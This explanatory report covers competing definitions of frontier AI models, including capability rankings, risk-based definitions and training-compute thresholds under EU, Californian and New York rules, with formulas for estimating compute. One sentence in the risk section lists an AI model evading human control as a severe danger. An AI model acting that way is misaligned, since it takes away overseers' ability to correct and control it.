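# Why it is disputed which AI models are the most advanced

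## What is the frontier of AI, and why does it matter where it lies?

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of capability that AI models have reached at a given time, and a frontier model is one at that level. Companies, researchers and governments often use both terms, and several laws attach duties to the most advanced models, but there is no agreement on which models those are. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviewed the definitions in use as late as November 2026 and found no single accepted one. The definitions rely on different criteria, which pick out different models. Some authors compare a model's abilities with those of its rivals, some also consider the harm it might do, and governments often go by the amount of computation used to train it.

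### The basic terms

An AI model is a mathematical function, stored as a file of numbers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The numbers are its parameters, also called weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training adjusts the parameters using a vast number of examples until the outputs are good.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than the speed at which they are performed. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers a question or does a task. Developers can often get better answers from the same parameters by using more inference compute.

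A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In a test or a product, the model usually runs inside a harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access to the model.

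### Seven models from May 2026

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) described frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time. Sexton named seven: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek V4 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The memo gives no criteria for choosing them. It lists one model per company, which suggests that Sexton was picking leading companies more than ranking models.

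Mistral is probably on the list because of the company's own wording. For that entry, Sexton cites the launch announcement, in which Mistral AI wrote that Large 3 "joins the ranks of frontier instruction-fine-tuned open-source models". That is a claim about openly released models of one type, but on the list it became a claim about all models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also used the word in a restricted way when it tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, writing of Chinese companies at a "domestic frontier" and at a "global open-weight model frontier". A model can lead one of these groups while being far behind in another.

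### Close enough to the best

The most common kind of definition ranks models against each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies, needed a rule for membership. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than "state of the art" to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

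*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of AI companies, uses almost the same definition, under which a model may trail the best by at most a year on a wide range of general benchmarks. The definition covers systems as well as models, so in principle a model in a good harness could qualify even if the bare model would not.

Applying either rule requires a set of tests, scores for all the contenders, and the date each older model came into wide use. The score a model must beat then rises over time without any change to the rule. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), the record stood at about 137 from September 2024 and had reached 147 by April 2025, when OpenAI released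 o3. So a model judged in early December 2025 had to beat 137, and the same model judged in mid-May 2026 had to beat 147.

The number of models a 12-month rule covers depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The rule would therefore cover models within 14 points of the frontier at the faster pace, but only those within 6 points at the slower one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, even though those systems might be no safer than before.

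DeepSeek V4 passes the 12-month test on either of two estimates. CAISI, a US government center, ran the Pro version on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that are not fully public. A six-month rule would include DeepSeek V4 only if the company's figures were used.

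Mistral Large 3 almost certainly fails. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, another single score built from many benchmarks, and the firm's *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* gives the model 9 points. OpenAI's o3, which had been out for 13 months when Sexton's memo appeared, has about 30 in the firm's *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*, which compares it with a newer and stronger Mistral model. These scores may not be directly comparable, because the firm keeps changing the tests behind the index. GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 points in the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from July, and 47 on the version announced in September. But the 21-point gap between Mistral Large 3 and o3 is considerably larger than that 12-point drop.

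Some relative definitions are stricter. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit refer to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, with no grace period. In one calculation, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) counts a model as frontier only if its Epoch index score beats that of every model released before it. The table applies this record rule and the 12-month rule to the seven models. The scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a second-hand copy of Artificial Analysis's figures for 7 June, so the record column only approximates the paper's rule, which uses the Epoch index.

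| Model | Released | Index score, June 2026 | Record at release? | Passes the 12-month rule in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 60.2 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 57.3 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 57.2 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 53.2 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 51.5 | no | yes |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | not in the top 13 | very unlikely | probably |
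| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 9 (other version of the index) | no | no |

The verdict on Muse Spark is a guess based on its July update, which scored 51 when Claude Opus 4.8 had 56. Claude Opus 4.7 has a "yes" in the record column because it scored a tenth of a point higher than Gemini, a difference far too small to matter.

The list also omits models that outscored some it includes. Three weeks after the memo, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max (56.6), MiniMax M3 (54.7) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (53.8) all scored higher than Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same measure. Any cutoff low enough to include DeepSeek V4 would also include these three models and OpenAI's older GPT-5.4. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company missing from the list, released Kimi K3, which took third place overall.

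A relative definition must also specify which kinds of model are compared. The Forum and Brundage and colleagues include only general-purpose models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by an international body based in China, also includes models at the frontier of specialised domains, and the agents and robots built on them. A model that only designs proteins could be a frontier model under that wording but not under the Forum's. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index and still be very capable in its own field, so general indices are little help in judging such models.

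### Capable and dangerous

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models by the harm they could do instead of their rank among other models. Under its definition, they are highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, mass-producing personalised disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyber attacks, and evading human control.

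The word "could" matters in Anderljung and colleagues' definition because in 2023 they saw no sign that any existing broadly capable model had dangerous capabilities, so a test of proven danger would have covered nothing. Many of the precautions they proposed also have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it, and they admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Some of them preferred a definition based on whether a developer aims at novel and broad capabilities. Regulators could apply that definition by covering any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use.

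A model can also stop counting as a frontier model even if no better one has come along. If society gets better at defending itself against some kind of attack, a model that once posed a severe risk may no longer pose one.

Applying this definition to the seven models requires tests of particular dangers. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, based on part of the set, which matched the small GPT-5.4 mini. These results make GPT-5.5 the more plausible frontier model, but Anderljung and colleagues did not specify where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, so a score of 71% is not enough to establish that it qualifies. DeepSeek V4's open weights are also a reason not to exclude it, because Anderljung and colleagues include any foundation model that someone could train further into a severe risk in one narrow field, and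 anyone can download DeepSeek V4 and try to do that.

The strongest candidates are missing from the list. Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' abilities in cyber offence and defence. Yet Anthropic's entry is Claude Opus 4.7, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five weeks earlier.

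### More than a fixed amount of training compute

A law can avoid these judgements by setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York use 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues noted that such a threshold is simple and objective, and that developers can tell before training whether a model will exceed it. At 2023 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost close to $100 million or more, so any developer who exceeded that threshold could presumably afford to comply with the law.

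*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so models below a compute threshold can eventually do what previously required a model above it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* accepts compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

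The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also keeps growing, because a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train never drops off the list, whereas every model eventually does under the 12-month rule. Sexton, citing Epoch AI, counts at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and reports a projection of 357 by 2030. Compute can also be used as a relative measure. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Epoch AI keeps a separate "frontier" dataset of models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

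A more basic difficulty with sorting the seven by compute is that outsiders often do not have the figures. Mistral Large 3 is among the better documented. Mistral AI says that the model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and that it was trained on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The usual estimate of compute multiplies the active parameters by the amount of training data, but Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it does not communicate about its training datasets. The number of chips gives a total only when combined with how long they ran and how fully they were used. Mistral Large 3 could therefore be above or below the European threshold. If it is above, its compute will keep it there even if it falls far behind newer models.

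### What depends on the answer

Whether a model counts as a frontier model determines what the law requires of its developer. Sexton lists cybersecurity and reporting requirements in the EU for models with "systemic risk", and incident reports and published risk assessments in California and New York. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that if a law's scope is vague, some companies will comply with rules that do not apply to them and others will unintentionally break rules that do. The threshold can also be too low. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, because otherwise the rules would burden small and academic developers who add very little to the risk.

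Companies also use the word "frontier" in advertising, as Mistral's announcement shows. The Forum's rule makes it part of the test for membership, and members share safety information with their competitors in the group.

Governments use the frontier to decide what to test and to judge where their country stands. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess the state of international AI competition. CAISI did both when it scored DeepSeek V4 and estimated that the United States leads China by about eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the lead is about two months.

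## How is the size of a model measured, and who knows the figures?

A model's size can mean its total number of parameters, the number of parameters it uses on each piece of text, or the amount of computation used to train it. One model can be larger than another by one measure and smaller by a different one. The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law all refer to training compute, which is usually the hardest of these figures for outsiders to find.

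### Total and active parameters

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

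Mistral Large 4 is therefore 2.6 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B by total parameters, but about an eighth of its size by active parameters. The total determines how much memory a company needs to run the model. The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token requires, so it is the one to use when estimating training compute.

### Estimating compute from parameters and data

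The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then compares the prediction with the correct answer and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4 operations per active parameter, 2 to calculate how the error depends on the inputs to each layer and 2 to calculate how it depends on the parameters. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. The formula omits part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is usually small but grows with the length of the text.

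Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 34 trillion tokens of training data, according to the formula (10^25 divided by 6 × 49 billion). That is more than twice the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama, but it is not implausible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, include two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. With Llama's token count, pre-training Mistral Large 4 would have taken 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less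 than half the threshold. Mistakenly using the total parameters in that calculation would give 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 21 times too much.

### Estimating compute from hardware

A developer can also start from the chips it used:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In one of the European Commission's examples, an unnamed language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation, so the total is a little over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

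For Mistral Large 3, which was trained on 3,000 H200 chips, the method's result depends heavily on the missing figures. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 in the usual 16-bit number format. The chips would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 98 days at 40% utilisation, or 130 days at 30%.

Even developers do not always know their own utilisation. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models trained entirely on text that other models generated. The developers had not tracked utilisation for every job, so the paper assumes 20% and estimates that producing the final dataset took 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the real utilisation was 30%, the true figure is 50% higher. *Thomson* (2026) estimates the compute of its larger model from utilisation measured while training its smaller one.

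The two methods can also disagree because they count different work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The European guidelines allow developers to leave out this repeated work, so a hardware estimate that includes it could be a third too high.

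The AI company Cohere complained in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that it was unclear how to count FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues still found no standard method that worked across different model designs and ways of training. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, as part of a group of experts whose work, according to the JRC, informed the guidelines.

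The European Commission let developers choose the method, provided that their best estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose model used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold, could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, which is below it. An error of 30% would not change whether Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold.

### What counts as training

The result of either formula depends on which computation is included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model huge amounts of varied data to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, they improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

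Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, but post-training is growing, and an estimate based only on pre-training tokens leaves it out. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, a shift they say they probably would not have predicted a year earlier. Reinforcement learning is also hard to count, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task and something has to score them. *Thomson* reports that 32 of Nvidia's B200 chips were set aside in each stage of reinforcement learning to run a scoring model, and it includes them in the total as a separate item.

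The European Commission generally expects developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let a developer lower its total by publishing its dataset.

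The guidelines exclude failed experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. This can exclude a lot of work. In *It's All Training*, the final dataset took 6,144.6 of the project's 16,044 chip-hours, and the other 62% went on exploratory development. The guidelines do not mention training runs that crash partway through. The steps up to the last saved copy shaped the final parameters, so they should count, while steps the developer lost and had to repeat presumably do not.

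A developer that merges the parameters of several models, or starts training from existing parameters, must include the compute that produced them. If it instead distils a larger model, by training a smaller one on its outputs, it does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. It must count the compute used to generate the outputs only if they are private. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a smaller one, and report a total below 10^25 for the smaller model. Developers may also leave out the compute used for safety testing and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning.

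California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, has a much shorter rule. The total number of operations must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. It does not mention synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments, and gives no formula or margin of error.

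Another option is to set a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, found four that set compute thresholds. One of them would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

### Models that another company has modified

Under the European Commission's guidelines, all later training by the original developer counts toward the same model's total compute, even after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

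The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few modifications to exceed the limit at first. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In late August 2026, it still offered the 2025 version on its download page.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 22% of the original amount, and the first company's total is still below the threshold, so neither would automatically have the extra duties. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, since it can do so without relying on the compute threshold.

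### One invented model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. It also generates 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model of the same size, keeps the best trillion for training, and distils some abilities from a larger model that it never releases. The table shows which compute would count.

| Computation | FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
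|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Generating the synthetic data | 0.5 × 10^25 | yes | unclear |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | no | probably not |
| Training the larger model | 15 × 10^25 | no | probably not |
| Total that counts | | 10.3 × 10^25 | 9.8 or 10.3 × 10^25 |

The model is ten times over the European threshold, so it exceeds that threshold however the total is counted. California's limit is 10^26 FLOP, and the model is just above it only if the synthetic data is counted. SB 53 lists things that the total must include but does not state that the list is complete, so a lawyer could argue for or against counting the synthetic data.

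Now suppose the company releases the parameters and a second company fine-tunes the model with another 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is far below the limit for becoming responsible for the model in the EU, which is a third of the original's European total, or about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the original developer had kept its figures secret and the second company could not estimate them, the limit would drop to about 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same fine-tuning would make the second company responsible for a model with systemic risk.

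Under California's SB 53, the fine-tuning would bring the model's total to at least 10.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the limit even without counting the synthetic data. The second company would probably still not be a "frontier developer", because the law defines that term by the computing power a developer has itself used or intends to use.

### Who has the figures

Before a training run begins, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, because they have to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would usually be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before pre-training starts, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain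 the method. Developers submit it through an online platform, which keeps the information confidential according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The public usually learns much less. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

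Outsiders can use the parameter formula when a developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, or the hardware formula when it publishes the chip-hours. Otherwise they have to guess several inputs, and the errors multiply. If the estimates of active parameters and training tokens are each off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of four. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for closed frontier models released in 2026.

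An outsider can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this method to find models that developers should have reported. The estimates cannot be used to test whether more compute makes a model more capable, because they are based on that assumption.

### Checking what developers report

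Regulators rely mainly on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed training runs. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules with fines in August 2026, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

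Erben and colleagues recommend making developers report estimates by both methods, since a large difference between them would suggest a mistake or a false report. This would take little effort and is probably worth doing, but a developer could falsify both estimates so that they match. Regulators would therefore also need independent evidence, such as cloud companies' records of how many chips each customer used. They could also keep a list of large computing clusters and protect employees who report violations. Erben and colleagues doubt that thorough checking is feasible without new laws or international agreements, partly because it is unclear whether the AI Act allows regulators to obtain data from cloud companies.

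Ansari thinks cloud billing records can be used now, although they do not cover companies that own their chips or split a training run between several cloud providers. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their training.

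The most direct check would be a tamper-resistant meter in each chip to count its operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain performance counters, but these are designed for debugging, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use.

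The lack of reliable figures also makes it harder for regulators to keep a compute threshold up to date. Erben and colleagues think compute is best used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower figure covers too many older models. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Such a threshold would be too low if the companies with the largest runs kept their figures secret.

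## Is the model trained with the most compute the most capable?

Compute thresholds can identify frontier models only if more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. For years this was true even among the leading models. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* stated that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. By August 2025 that was no longer true. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but had probably taken less compute to train.

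### Why more compute usually helps

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate loss to the resources a developer puts in. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

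L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can shrink both terms, although each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

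Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods had little time to improve between releases, so the models come close to a natural experiment on the effect of compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then extrapolated from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. The extrapolation is rough because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's, but the result is evidence that adding compute still improved models.

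However, training compute predicts a model's loss fairly well but its particular abilities much less well. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. The article responds that an exactly correct result is often what matters.

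### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They still consider compute the best measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, mainly because developers know it in advance, while they can test capabilities only once a model exists.

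Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could make a model do badly on a known benchmark without making it less useful, but cutting the training compute and changing nothing else normally produces a worse model.

The third attraction is that a high compute threshold exempts most small companies and universities, because few organisations can afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million, assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for each H100 chip.

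Both works support using compute only as a first filter. Under their approach, a model above the threshold has to be reported and tested, and the test results then determine most of the precautions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace both the metric and the threshold value.

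This defence does not require the model trained with the most compute to be the most capable. A filter can still work if it puts the models above its threshold in the wrong order, but it fails if highly capable models fall below the threshold.

There is some evidence that models trained with less compute can match the leaders. Bommasani and colleagues list examples of frontier models as of March 2025, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Even if it was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, the most the European Commission assumes in any of its examples, its pre-training would have taken only 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1, also on the list, has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are below the European threshold and far below California's. The list gives no test scores, so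 it is weak evidence that these models matched the leaders, but either threshold would have excluded two models that California's own advisers considered frontier models.

### The case against

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to be useful. No government had then explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

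Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against using compute to measure capability than they seem, because they count parameters rather than compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training one with 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens. Some of the small models did well because their developers trained them for a very long time, and that training would count toward a compute threshold.

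Hooker's argument that models can improve with little or no extra training compute is harder to answer. Developers can select better data, or let the model use tools and search for documents. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker adds that if risk is judged by compute, two models trained with the same amount count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

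Heim and Koessler accepted the estimate of 5 to 20 times. They replied that Hooker raised relevant problems but overlooked the limited purpose of a filter. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but that expectation has not held up well.

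### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and took far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

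Epoch AI estimates that newer post-training methods let a model reach a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. It warns that the tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

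OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments, too much specially prepared data and too much time, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for the model's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for output tokens.

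The table compares the available compute figures, drawn from Epoch AI and tmychow, with capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | no | 1 | 1.60 |
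| GPT-4.5 | no | about 10 times (pre-training) | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | less than 3 times | 2.22 |
| o3 | yes | less than 3 times | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | yes | probably less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

Of the models that were not trained to reason at length, GPT-4.5 has the highest score in Ho, Denain and colleagues' published selection, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.97. It scores lower than reasoning models trained with less than a third of its compute. Training compute therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to how models rank when they are trained in similar ways, but a poor one when their training methods differ. Part of the reasoning models' lead comes from the extra compute they use to answer each question.

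Epoch AI names Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as another model with unusually high training compute that did not clearly beat its rivals. It also estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, slightly more than it would expect for GPT-4.5. Yet Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, 2.51 to 2.65.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A company's total research compute may therefore predict its position better than the compute used to train any one model. The legal thresholds, however,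 count compute per model.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. Companies were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further increases would then be as expensive as any others. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders cannot check the prediction.

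### How quickly the same capability needs less compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a factor per year. If the factor is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched with 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

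Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the figure of about 3 from the losses of 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard collections of text. They added time to the scaling law, so that each year has the same effect as multiplying the parameters and training data by a fixed amount. In the version that fitted best, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the methods that made GPT-5 possible.

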